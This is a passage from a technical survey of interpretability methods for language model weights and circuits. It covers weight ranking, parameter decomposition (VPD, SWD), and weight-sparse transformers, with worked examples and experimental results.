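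Interference is therefore only part of what makes global circuits hard to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for describing this model compactly, and that a better measure of each weight's importance would not help much. They also found that their measure of effectiveness gave similar results to a version of expected attribution. This supports using ERA and similar scores as substitutes in large models, where calculating helpfulness for every weight takes too much compute.

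### Keeping only unusually large weights

WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, avoids the dependence on a dataset. It assumes that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the other weights of the same kind. To describe a transcoder feature, it takes three steps:

1. Compare the feature's read direction with the embedding of every token, and keep the tokens with unusually high scores.
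2. Find earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on these tokens and keep only those that activate the feature.

In the second step, "unusually large" means more than three standard deviations above the mean. If a feature's incoming weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the cutoff is 0.15. In the earlier example, WeightLens would keep the connection with a weight of 0.8 and drop the one with 0.1, the opposite of TWERA's ranking. If the 0.8 connection is interference, the third step may correct the mistake, because the tokens found through that connection probably won't activate the feature.

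This final check tests tokens rather than connections, since a token can also activate a feature by another route. The cutoff can also discard real connections of ordinary size, which the toy model of Olah and colleagues suggests may be common.

WeightLens described features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context at least as well as existing methods, which use a dataset and a language model to write descriptions. It can't describe features that depend on context. For these, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens, which traces what activated a feature on real examples and groups examples with similar causes. Unlike WeightLens, CircuitLens therefore depends on data.

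### Learning which weights to keep

Matryoshka attribution, from Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learns a ranking by testing many weights together. This matters because two weights can each seem unnecessary when the other is present. Every weight starts with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random number k of weights to keep.
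2. Give each weight a mask value of sigmoid(score + c), where the sigmoid converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Choose c so that the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with each weight partly ablated according to its mask value, and calculate the loss.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss.

If three weights have scores of 2, 0 and −2, and k = 1.5, then c is 0 and the mask values are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Changing k changes all the mask values but not their order, so the same ranking can be used to choose a circuit of any size.

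Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on a copy of the toy model with 128 inputs. The copy differed from the original only in that they kept W_down fixed at random values, to reproduce the original pattern of interference. They compared the method with ranking by virtual weight, ERA, TWERA and how often two features are active together. Matryoshka attribution did much better than all four at finding the weights that matter for the loss. Expected Gradients, a gradient-based method, also beat all four and was the best at recovering the known connections in A.

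The toy network reached a lower loss with only its highest-ranked weights than with all of them. We would expect this if the removed weights were harmful interference.

The method has also worked on full language models, though there the edges were connections between heads and MLP layers. It ranked first on the MIB benchmark, with an average area under the faithfulness curve of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. A value this far above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. Virtual weights between features would be harder to rank this way in a large model, because the method needs a score for every pair of features.

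If an interference weight causes a particular mistake, leaving it out of the circuit improves the circuit's score but also removes the explanation for the mistake.

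## Splitting a trained model's weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original, and uses these pieces as the units of a circuit. Virtual weights, by contrast, connect features that researchers have already learned from a model's activations.

Each piece is usually a *parameter subcomponent*, a rank-one matrix formed from two vectors:

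W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ, summed over subcomponents c

When the matrix multiplies an activation vector x, subcomponent c reads along the direction v_c by taking the inner product of v_c and x. It then writes along the direction u_c by adding u_c, scaled by that inner product, to the output.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which is the number of independent directions in its output. In the example of three concepts in two dimensions, the matrix that places the concepts in the layer has their directions as its columns, so its rows are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), and its rank is 2. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, produces two pieces, and each responds to at least two of the concepts. But the matrix is also the sum of three rank-one subcomponents, one for each column. When only the first concept is active, the other two subcomponents contribute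 nothing, so a researcher can ignore them.

### Four aims for a decomposition

There are endless ways to split a matrix, so researchers need criteria for choosing one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for pieces with four properties:

- The pieces add up to the model's weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Any set of pieces that includes the needed ones is enough to produce the model's output.
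- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third aim is stricter than it may seem. If two pieces push the output equally far in opposite directions, removing both doesn't change the output, but removing either one alone does, so both count as needed.

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has two predecessors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which used components as large as the whole network and chose the most important ones with gradient attributions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the method of the same name (SPD), which used rank-one subcomponents and learned which ones each input needs by ablating the others at random. Both papers tested their methods on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen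 and Riggs, 2025) then applied SPD to a toy model of induction and to one layer of GPT-2 small.

### How VPD works

VPD trains the subcomponents together with a second network that predicts which ones the model needs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text and give its activations to the second network. For every subcomponent at every token, this network predicts a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that ablating it should make no difference.
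2. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g) · r, where r is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Run the model with the masked weights and measure how far its predictions diverge from the original's.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce this divergence while keeping the importances low.

If g is 1, the mask is 1 for any r. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent may be absent, partly present or fully present. Training therefore covers many combinations of the unneeded subcomponents, not only the case where all are absent.

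For each matrix, VPD also keeps a remainder, which is the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. The subcomponents and the remainder therefore add up to the original weights. VPD always treats the remainder as unneeded and penalises its size.

SPD chose r at random, which can miss serious errors. Suppose the second network marks 100 subcomponents as unneeded. Half of them add 1 to a logit and half subtract 1, so they cancel out. If each one is present at a random strength, the logit typically moves by about 3. If the 50 positive ones are kept and the 50 negative ones are removed, it rises by 50. Random ablation almost never produces a combination like that. VPD therefore uses random values of r in one part of its loss and values that gradient ascent chooses to do the most damage in another. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this adversarial part, gradient ascent could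 find ablations that made the predictions worse than random ones.

However, the adversarial test can be too strict. If the 100 small effects are interference from circuits that the model isn't using, a good explanation should be able to leave them out. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the same r for every text in a batch, so that the test finds ablations that do damage across many texts instead of ones that depend on the noise in a single text.

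A rank-one subcomponent can still serve two unrelated functions. To discourage this, VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than s, the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is needed. The penalty is roughly s · log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent needed on 8 tokens therefore adds about 25 to the loss, and splitting it into two subcomponents needed on 4 tokens each reduces that to about 19.

### Results on a small language model

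Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model they had trained, which has four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

The table shows the model's loss with different sets of subcomponents. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

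| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed subcomponents only | 2.94 | 12% |

Together, the subcomponents reproduce the model almost perfectly, but the few that VPD marks as needed at each token leave out much of what the model learned.

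The researchers then replaced only the MLP layers and compared VPD with transcoders. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units, under each of three ways of counting units. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually train to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the best ones beat VPD. One set of per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

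Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. When all the MLP layers are replaced at once, each replacement can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain errors from earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received the altered ones. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to work well as a group without each one copying its own MLP layer. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition, so its advantage is more in stability than in accuracy.

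To compare how interpretable the units are, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The subcomponents scored better than features trained on the final predictions.

### Feature splitting and repeatability

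VPD seems to largely avoid feature splitting. The researchers trained versions with half, two and four times the usual number of available subcomponents. The number in use, as counted for this test, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew with dictionary size. VPD's number stayed steady because splitting a subcomponent into several narrow ones doesn't help if the unneeded ones may come back at any strength. If two near-copies are present when the model needs only one, the output is too large.

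A second test is less convincing. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of the features matched more than one feature in a larger transcoder, while 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in a small VPD run matched more than one in a larger run. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. But even two VPD runs of the same size, with different random starting values, had an average best similarity of only 0.48, so many subcomponents may have had no match, whether or not they had split.

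This also means VPD doesn't find the same pieces in each run. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 on the same comparison between runs, and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. But a researcher can't treat the pieces from one run as the model's only natural parts.

### Attention spread over several heads

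A subcomponent of a query or key matrix covers all the heads in a layer, so VPD can describe a computation that no head performs alone. In the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0), every query and key subcomponent had some weight in more than one head. This is only weak evidence of a shared computation, so the researchers also examined what the subcomponents do.

A head's attention score is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent:

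score in head h = Σ (v_q · x_t) (u_qʰ · R u_kʰ) (v_k · x_t′), summed over pairs q, k

Here x_t and x_t′ are the activations at the two tokens, u_qʰ and u_kʰ are the parts of the write vectors that belong to head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. This resembles the sum over pairs of features that Kamath and colleagues used, but the pairs here come from the weights and are relatively few. With 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, the layer has 720 pairs.

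One pair of subcomponents explains much of the attention to recent tokens. Both are needed on more than 96 per cent of tokens, and they raise the attention score most at short distances, in several heads at once. Researchers would normally label one of these heads a "previous token head", since it gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. Ablating the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

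The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads.

A third behaviour involves a query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". The model depends on it mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is". Two key subcomponents respond to those preceding words, and together with the query subcomponent they detect such phrases. This detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

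### Circuits for a pronoun and a bracket

To find a circuit for one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and search for new importances that preserve only that prediction. They did this for "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her" at a probability of 0.586. The circuit has 150 subcomponents and two main routes:

- Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the word "lost". Ablating the last subcomponent on this route changes the model's top prediction to "his".
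- Subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to the verb "lost" and make pronouns more likely.

They also repeated the search without random or adversarial ablations, so it only had to find subcomponents that produce "her" on their own. This left six subcomponents, nearly all on the same two routes.

| Circuit | Probability of "her" with the circuit alone | Probability under adversarial ablation |
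|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | less than 0.0005 |

The six-part circuit leaves out the parts of the model that favour other words and the parts that counteract them. It still looks excellent by the usual test, because it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model. Because of these omissions, Bushnaq and colleagues call such small circuits mechanistically unfaithful, and they believe much earlier work on circuits has the same problem.

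Their evidence shows that the small circuit is incomplete, but the adversarial test overstates how incomplete it is. The test combines ablations that would never occur in a normal run, so a part that can ruin the prediction under those conditions may do little on the real prompt. The six subcomponents still help explain the mechanism. A similar circuit for "The prince lost" also has six subcomponents, and it predicts "his" even when run on the princess sentence. The four subcomponents that carry gender in the prince circuit respond in both male and female contexts, which suggests that "his" is the model's default.

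The bracket circuit shows more clearly what the usual test can miss. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Attention in the second, third and fourth layers carries information about the opening bracket to "v". In the real model, ablating the circuit's second-layer attention outputs lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. Ablating its third-layer attention outputs lowered it to 0.02 and made other closing brackets more likely, so the third layer seems to help determine which kind of bracket is open.

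The full circuit for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. When the researchers kept only those subcomponents and removed the second layer's attention outputs, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1. Someone relying on that test would have concluded that the layer was unnecessary. An ordinary ablation of the full model was enough to show the mistake.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

The researchers also changed what the model predicts in emoticons. They found a subcomponent in the third MLP layer that is active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would produce surprised faces:

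W′ = W − (u + α û_o) vᵀ

Here û_o is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because v · x is negative on emoticons. The edit made "o" much more likely where the subcomponent was active.

For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (small additions to a weight matrix) to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The researchers also chose this task because the model has a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment supports their description of the subcomponent, because the edit had the effect expected from it, but it doesn't show that manual edits are better than training.

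### Is explaining the graph enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a researcher who has explained an attribution graph has not yet explained the model's computation. In their circuits, the edge from one subcomponent to another is

edge = sensitivity · activation of the earlier one · its importance

where the sensitivity is the gradient along the direct route. An edge therefore records how much influence one subcomponent had on another for one prompt. It doesn't give the function that connects them, so nobody could use the graph alone to calculate the model's output.

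Gradient-based estimates can be misleading when an attention head is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a weight of 0.99, and one subcomponent contributes 6 to that token's score. Removing the subcomponent would lower the weight to 0.20, but the gradient-based estimate is 0.93, because small changes in the score hardly affect a weight so close to 1. A researcher could therefore study every edge of the graph and still underestimate this subcomponent's effect.

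The argument applies less strongly to the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, because a researcher can calculate the local replacement model's output from its features. But that model substitutes for the original on only one prompt. VPD works with the original model's nonlinear steps, so its edges are less exact but do not depend on a replacement model.

To explain the computation itself, researchers would have to describe how subcomponents combine inside the neurons of an MLP layer. In the worst case, each subcomponent's effect would depend on all the others. Bushnaq and colleagues took a first step by measuring how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs rarely did. Many of the exceptions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. This is encouraging, but the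 measure doesn't show how much an interaction changes the model's output.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

Their other argument is about how to get from explanations of single prompts to an explanation of the whole model. They begin with an obviously useless decomposition. It has a separate component for each text in the training data, which produces the model's output on that text and is marked as needed only there. One more component, which is never needed, makes the total equal the model's weights. Each text needs only one component, but the decomposition is a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works.

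The third aim rules this out. If the components for other texts may be present at any strength, they will interfere with the one the current text needs. A decomposition that passes this test also lets us combine explanations. Let S₁ contain the subcomponents needed for the first prompt and S₂ those needed for the second. Their union includes everything either prompt needs, so it must produce the right output on both. Repeating this would give a set that works for a whole task, then for several tasks, and eventually for everything the model does.

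The logic is sound, but it guarantees only that a combined set gives the right outputs, which is less than a global explanation. All 10,000 subcomponents together already give the right outputs. Combining circuits is informative only if prompts share subcomponents. The princess and prince circuits share 95 subcomponents at the same token positions, so together they have 215 instead of 310. Each prompt also has its own list of needed subcomponents, which avoids presenting two separate mechanisms as one.

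The evidence that VPD meets the third aim is mixed. Its loss improves from 2.94 to 2.84 when the unneeded subcomponents return at random strengths, so on average they help more than they interfere. The worst cases are very different:

| Steps of gradient ascent | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, gradient ascent finds combinations that ruin the predictions, even though it changes only subcomponents that VPD marked as unneeded, so the guarantee doesn't hold for every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is necessary and suggest judging it by the combinations researchers will use in practice. A natural test would be to merge the needed sets from many prompts and check the predictions on each prompt, since their argument relies on those combinations.

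### Other limits and the cost of VPD

VPD has no general measure of simplicity. It uses low rank and a penalty on frequent use as proxies, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to think these are the best ones. The importances are close to all-or-nothing, although subcomponents matter to different degrees. Grouping the subcomponents of a mechanism that spans several matrices takes a further step, and their grouping method considers only subcomponents needed at the same token. It could miss an induction mechanism, whose query and key parts may work at different positions. They traced the circuits by hand, on only a few prompts.

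Scaling up the method will be difficult. The network that predicts the importances is an eight-layer transformer. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the original model's training.

### Sparse Weight Decomposition

A cheaper method from August 2026 looks for a different kind of simplicity. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

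W ≈ AB, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, a rank-one piece like those in VPD. Each unit reads from and writes to only some of the available coordinates, but any unit can be active on any input. VPD instead uses few pieces at a time and lets each connect to every coordinate.

The method, SWD, chooses A and B to minimise the error in the matrix's output on a sample of real activations:

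error = E ‖hW − hAB‖², averaged over activation vectors h

For example, the second MLP matrix in a layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 × 768 entries, about 2.36 million. If K is half that number, the 768 units average 1,536 connections each, compared with 3,840 for a rank-one piece with no zeros.

SWD needs very little data because it trains neither a replacement network nor a network that predicts importances. For this matrix, 16,384 tokens were enough to keep the increase in the model's loss below 0.001. The transcoders in Yan and colleagues' comparison were trained on about 2 million tokens. SWD can also factorise the weights directly without any data, but the model then performs worse when most of the entries are zero.

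Yan and colleagues compared circuits on four tasks, including indirect object identification. They ranked each method's units by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones and mean-ablated the rest. SWD needed far fewer connections than transcoders to preserve the same share of the model's performance. The result was similar for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. Counting connections favours SWD because its units have fewer connections by design, but the researchers report that it also needed fewer units.

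The comparison with VPD is less informative because Yan and colleagues used a modified version for the circuits, since the original could not match the other methods' accuracy in this test. The modified version is trained only to reproduce the matrix's output from the needed components, without the adversarial ablations that are supposed to make VPD's explanations combine.

SWD also doesn't solve superposition. It normally uses no more units than the smaller dimension of the matrix, so it can't give every concept its own unit if there are more concepts than dimensions. Yan and colleagues inspected six units in a circuit for prompts about years, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. But the researchers warn against assuming that every unit is monosemantic or works independently. The units may also change with the data, the starting values and the number of nonzero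 entries, so the researchers describe their circuits as local and not unique.

Errors build up when SWD replaces more than one matrix. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, but a circuit found in the fine-tuned weights describes an altered copy of GPT-2.

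## Training models with few nonzero weights

Researchers can also change the model instead of the analysis. In *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and a circuit's edges are the model's own weights, as in the 2020 definition. Researchers can therefore draw the circuit without training a dictionary or a replacement model.

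A weight of zero also can't be an interference weight. In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls this the method's big advantage.

### How training keeps weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two entries and an update leaves it with 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.05, the result is 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough, so the researchers don't choose the connections in advance.

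Training starts with every weight allowed to be nonzero and gradually lowers the number allowed, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also allow only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero in most places in the network. With so few connections, spreading one concept over many neurons would use up weights the model needs elsewhere, which favours giving each concept its own neuron.

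### Pruning the model for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double closing quotation mark. Their units are very small: a neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or the point where a layer reads or writes one entry (channel) of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two units.

To find a circuit, they learn an on-off switch for every unit by minimising

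task loss + k · number of units switched on

where k sets the price of a unit. Units that are off keep their average activation over the training data. The researchers look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token.

At equal loss on general Python code, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model (an ordinary model with few zero weights). Counting edges favours sparse models, though, because ten channels that feed ten neurons have 100 edges in a dense model and may have only a handful in a sparse one. Removing the circuit from the sparse model and keeping everything else severely damaged the model's performance.

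### A circuit for closing a string

The clearest circuit closes a Python string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 units and 9 edges:

1. The embedding of the opening mark writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read those channels. One produces a signal that is positive for either mark, and the other produces a signal that is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
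3. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. It uses the second signal as its value.
4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

If the second signal is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, a head that gives the opening mark 0.9 of its attention writes 0.9 or −0.9, and the sign alone determines the answer.

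This circuit shows why the head attends to the opening mark, a step that attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out. The head's query seems to be constant. When Gao and colleagues checked this on the full range of training text, fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Those 9 weights are the same on every input, but they don't show what the other 32 edges do. Only some of the circuit's units kept the same meaning on general Python code.

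### How pruning can mislead

A pruned circuit can also perform a task differently from the full model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, even when size was measured in units instead of edges. On one of the three tasks the advantage was slight, and one of the three sparse models had none.

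Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the circuit should predict "when" after a sentence opening about a woman, such as "when rita went to the woods,", and "is" after one about a man. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the real task of predicting "she" or "he". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

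Circuits for sensible tasks had similar faults. In one circuit for pronouns, a head spread its attention evenly over all the words, although it attends strongly to the name in the full model. The head still worked because the remaining value units responded almost only to names.

Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the sentences used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss followed the second rule and failed when both people had the same gender.

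These results don't directly refute the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, and later suggested that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 units for the pronoun task. But both versions reward small circuits with a low loss, not agreement with the full model's internal steps. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits fail stricter tests, such as giving each removed unit a value it takes on some other text.

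Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. A reply to the post recommends letting an adversary choose which removed units to restore, which is how Bushnaq and colleagues test their parameter subcomponents.

### Predicting the full model's mistakes

Predictions about the unpruned model are better evidence. Gao and colleagues studied how a model predicts whether a list closes with "]" or "]]". In the circuit, each opening bracket produces a signal, and one attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head promotes "]]" when the average exceeds a threshold.

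An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than one among 10. The circuit therefore implies that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

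This circuit is less self-contained than the one for quotation marks. Its 6 main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers left out other units that have another 1,217 edges. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### What sparsity costs

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of this difference comes from hardware. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on its other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so they can't make good use of the faster units. Software that skips the zeros can help, but training still has to calculate a gradient for every weight, because any of them might become nonzero.

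In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero also makes predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights makes better predictions and has smaller circuits. If it has twice as many neurons, each has half as many connections on average. Gao and colleagues could not continue this trend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

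OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways forward: making training more efficient and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Yan and colleagues take the second route by factorising an ordinary model's weights.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried the second route by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another map translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other at a single point, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

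The researchers then used the sparse model to control the dense one. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single-quoted string. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single closing quote rose steeply. In a second test, they made a line starting with "return" look like one starting with "while", which should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less.

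Both experiments suggest that the dense model represents the same information in a form that the bridge can find, but they don't show that it computes the information in the same steps. The team calls these results preliminary.

### Testing one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it covers only the weights that the task uses. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead started from single weights and asked when each one matters on ordinary text. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: OpenAI's sparse Python model, Drori's sparse story model, a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and the dense model Pythia-70M.

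For each weight, the procedure is automatic:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these tokens and their surroundings to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that might describe them. A function could be "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Score each function by switching the weight on only where the function applies, and then only where it doesn't.
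4. Keep the best function and test it on new text.

The score combines two quantities:

recovery = 1 − (L_match − L_0) / (L_off − L_0)

inverse = 1 − (L_other − L_0) / (L_off − L_0)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

L_0 is the model's normal loss, and L_off is its loss with the weight removed. L_match is the loss with the weight on only where the function applies, and L_other is the loss with the weight on only where the function does not apply. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If the loss rises by 0.00004 when the weight is on only where the function applies, recovery is 0.9. If the loss rises by 0.00038 when the weight is on only where the function does not apply, the inverse is 0.05. With these values, the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its function applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens excludes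 descriptions that succeed by being very broad.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12 to 31 per cent, which is between the values in the two columns. The last column is safer to rely on, because a weight counts there only if its average score is high and clearly not due to chance. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

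Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may come from testing weights one at a time. A dense model spreads its computation over far more weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to describe. About a quarter of the sparse-model weights with a large effect on the loss passed.

Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable description. Some have effects too small to measure well. Others may have a clear role that the functions can't express, because the functions depend only on a few neighbouring tokens and not on conditions such as "inside an open string". The rest may serve several purposes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of all parameters have an explanation. In the Python model, where about 99 per cent of weights are zero, the explained share would exceed 99 per cent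 even though 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the strict test.

A description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. It can still correct a label for a larger unit, such as a neuron. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### A map of neurons for Python concepts

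In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) looked for the units in OpenAI's sparse model that respond to each of 106 Python concepts. The concepts are 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print". Wilam generated 63,800 short programs that combine the two and recorded which entries of each MLP layer's output were active at the last token. A unit counts as responding to loops, for example, if it is consistently active whichever built-in object the loop contains.

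Such a unit might respond only to the word "for". Wilam therefore wrote more programs in which a keyword appears but doesn't perform its function, such as "break" inside a comment, and removed the units that were also active on those programs. The table gives the totals for layer 5, using a high threshold for counting a unit as active.

| Concepts | Units in the maps | Units not explained by the keyword |
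|---|---|---|
| Six one-line statements, such as "import" and "break" | 16 | 10 |
| 18 other keyword statements, such as "for" and "if" | 55 | 32 |
| 34 built-in objects | 36 | 0 |

The model therefore seems to represent some syntax separately from the keywords. However, the numbers are small, averaging about three units or fewer per concept, and they depend on the threshold. At the lowest threshold, the share of units not explained by the keyword falls from 62.5 to 30 per cent for the one-line statements and from 58 to 9 per cent for the other keyword statements, but rises from 0 to 3 per cent for built-in objects. The zero for built-in objects may be partly due to the method, which keeps only what "print" has in common across every kind of syntax.

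Wilam describes these sets of units as circuits, but they have no edges, and Wilam did not ablate any units to see whether the model needs them. The programs with and without a concept also differ in other ways, since a program without the concept can be as short as "x = 42 # break". The map is most useful for choosing which units to study, and a researcher could then follow their few nonzero weights.

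Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that displays the same model's MLP connections with automatic labels. They have not yet fully validated the labels. Each neuron has separate labels for positive and negative activations, because both carry meaning. One neuron is positive on the keyword "for" and negative on the function "sorted", so even in a weight-sparse model a neuron can have two meanings.

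### Whether a sparse model explains only itself

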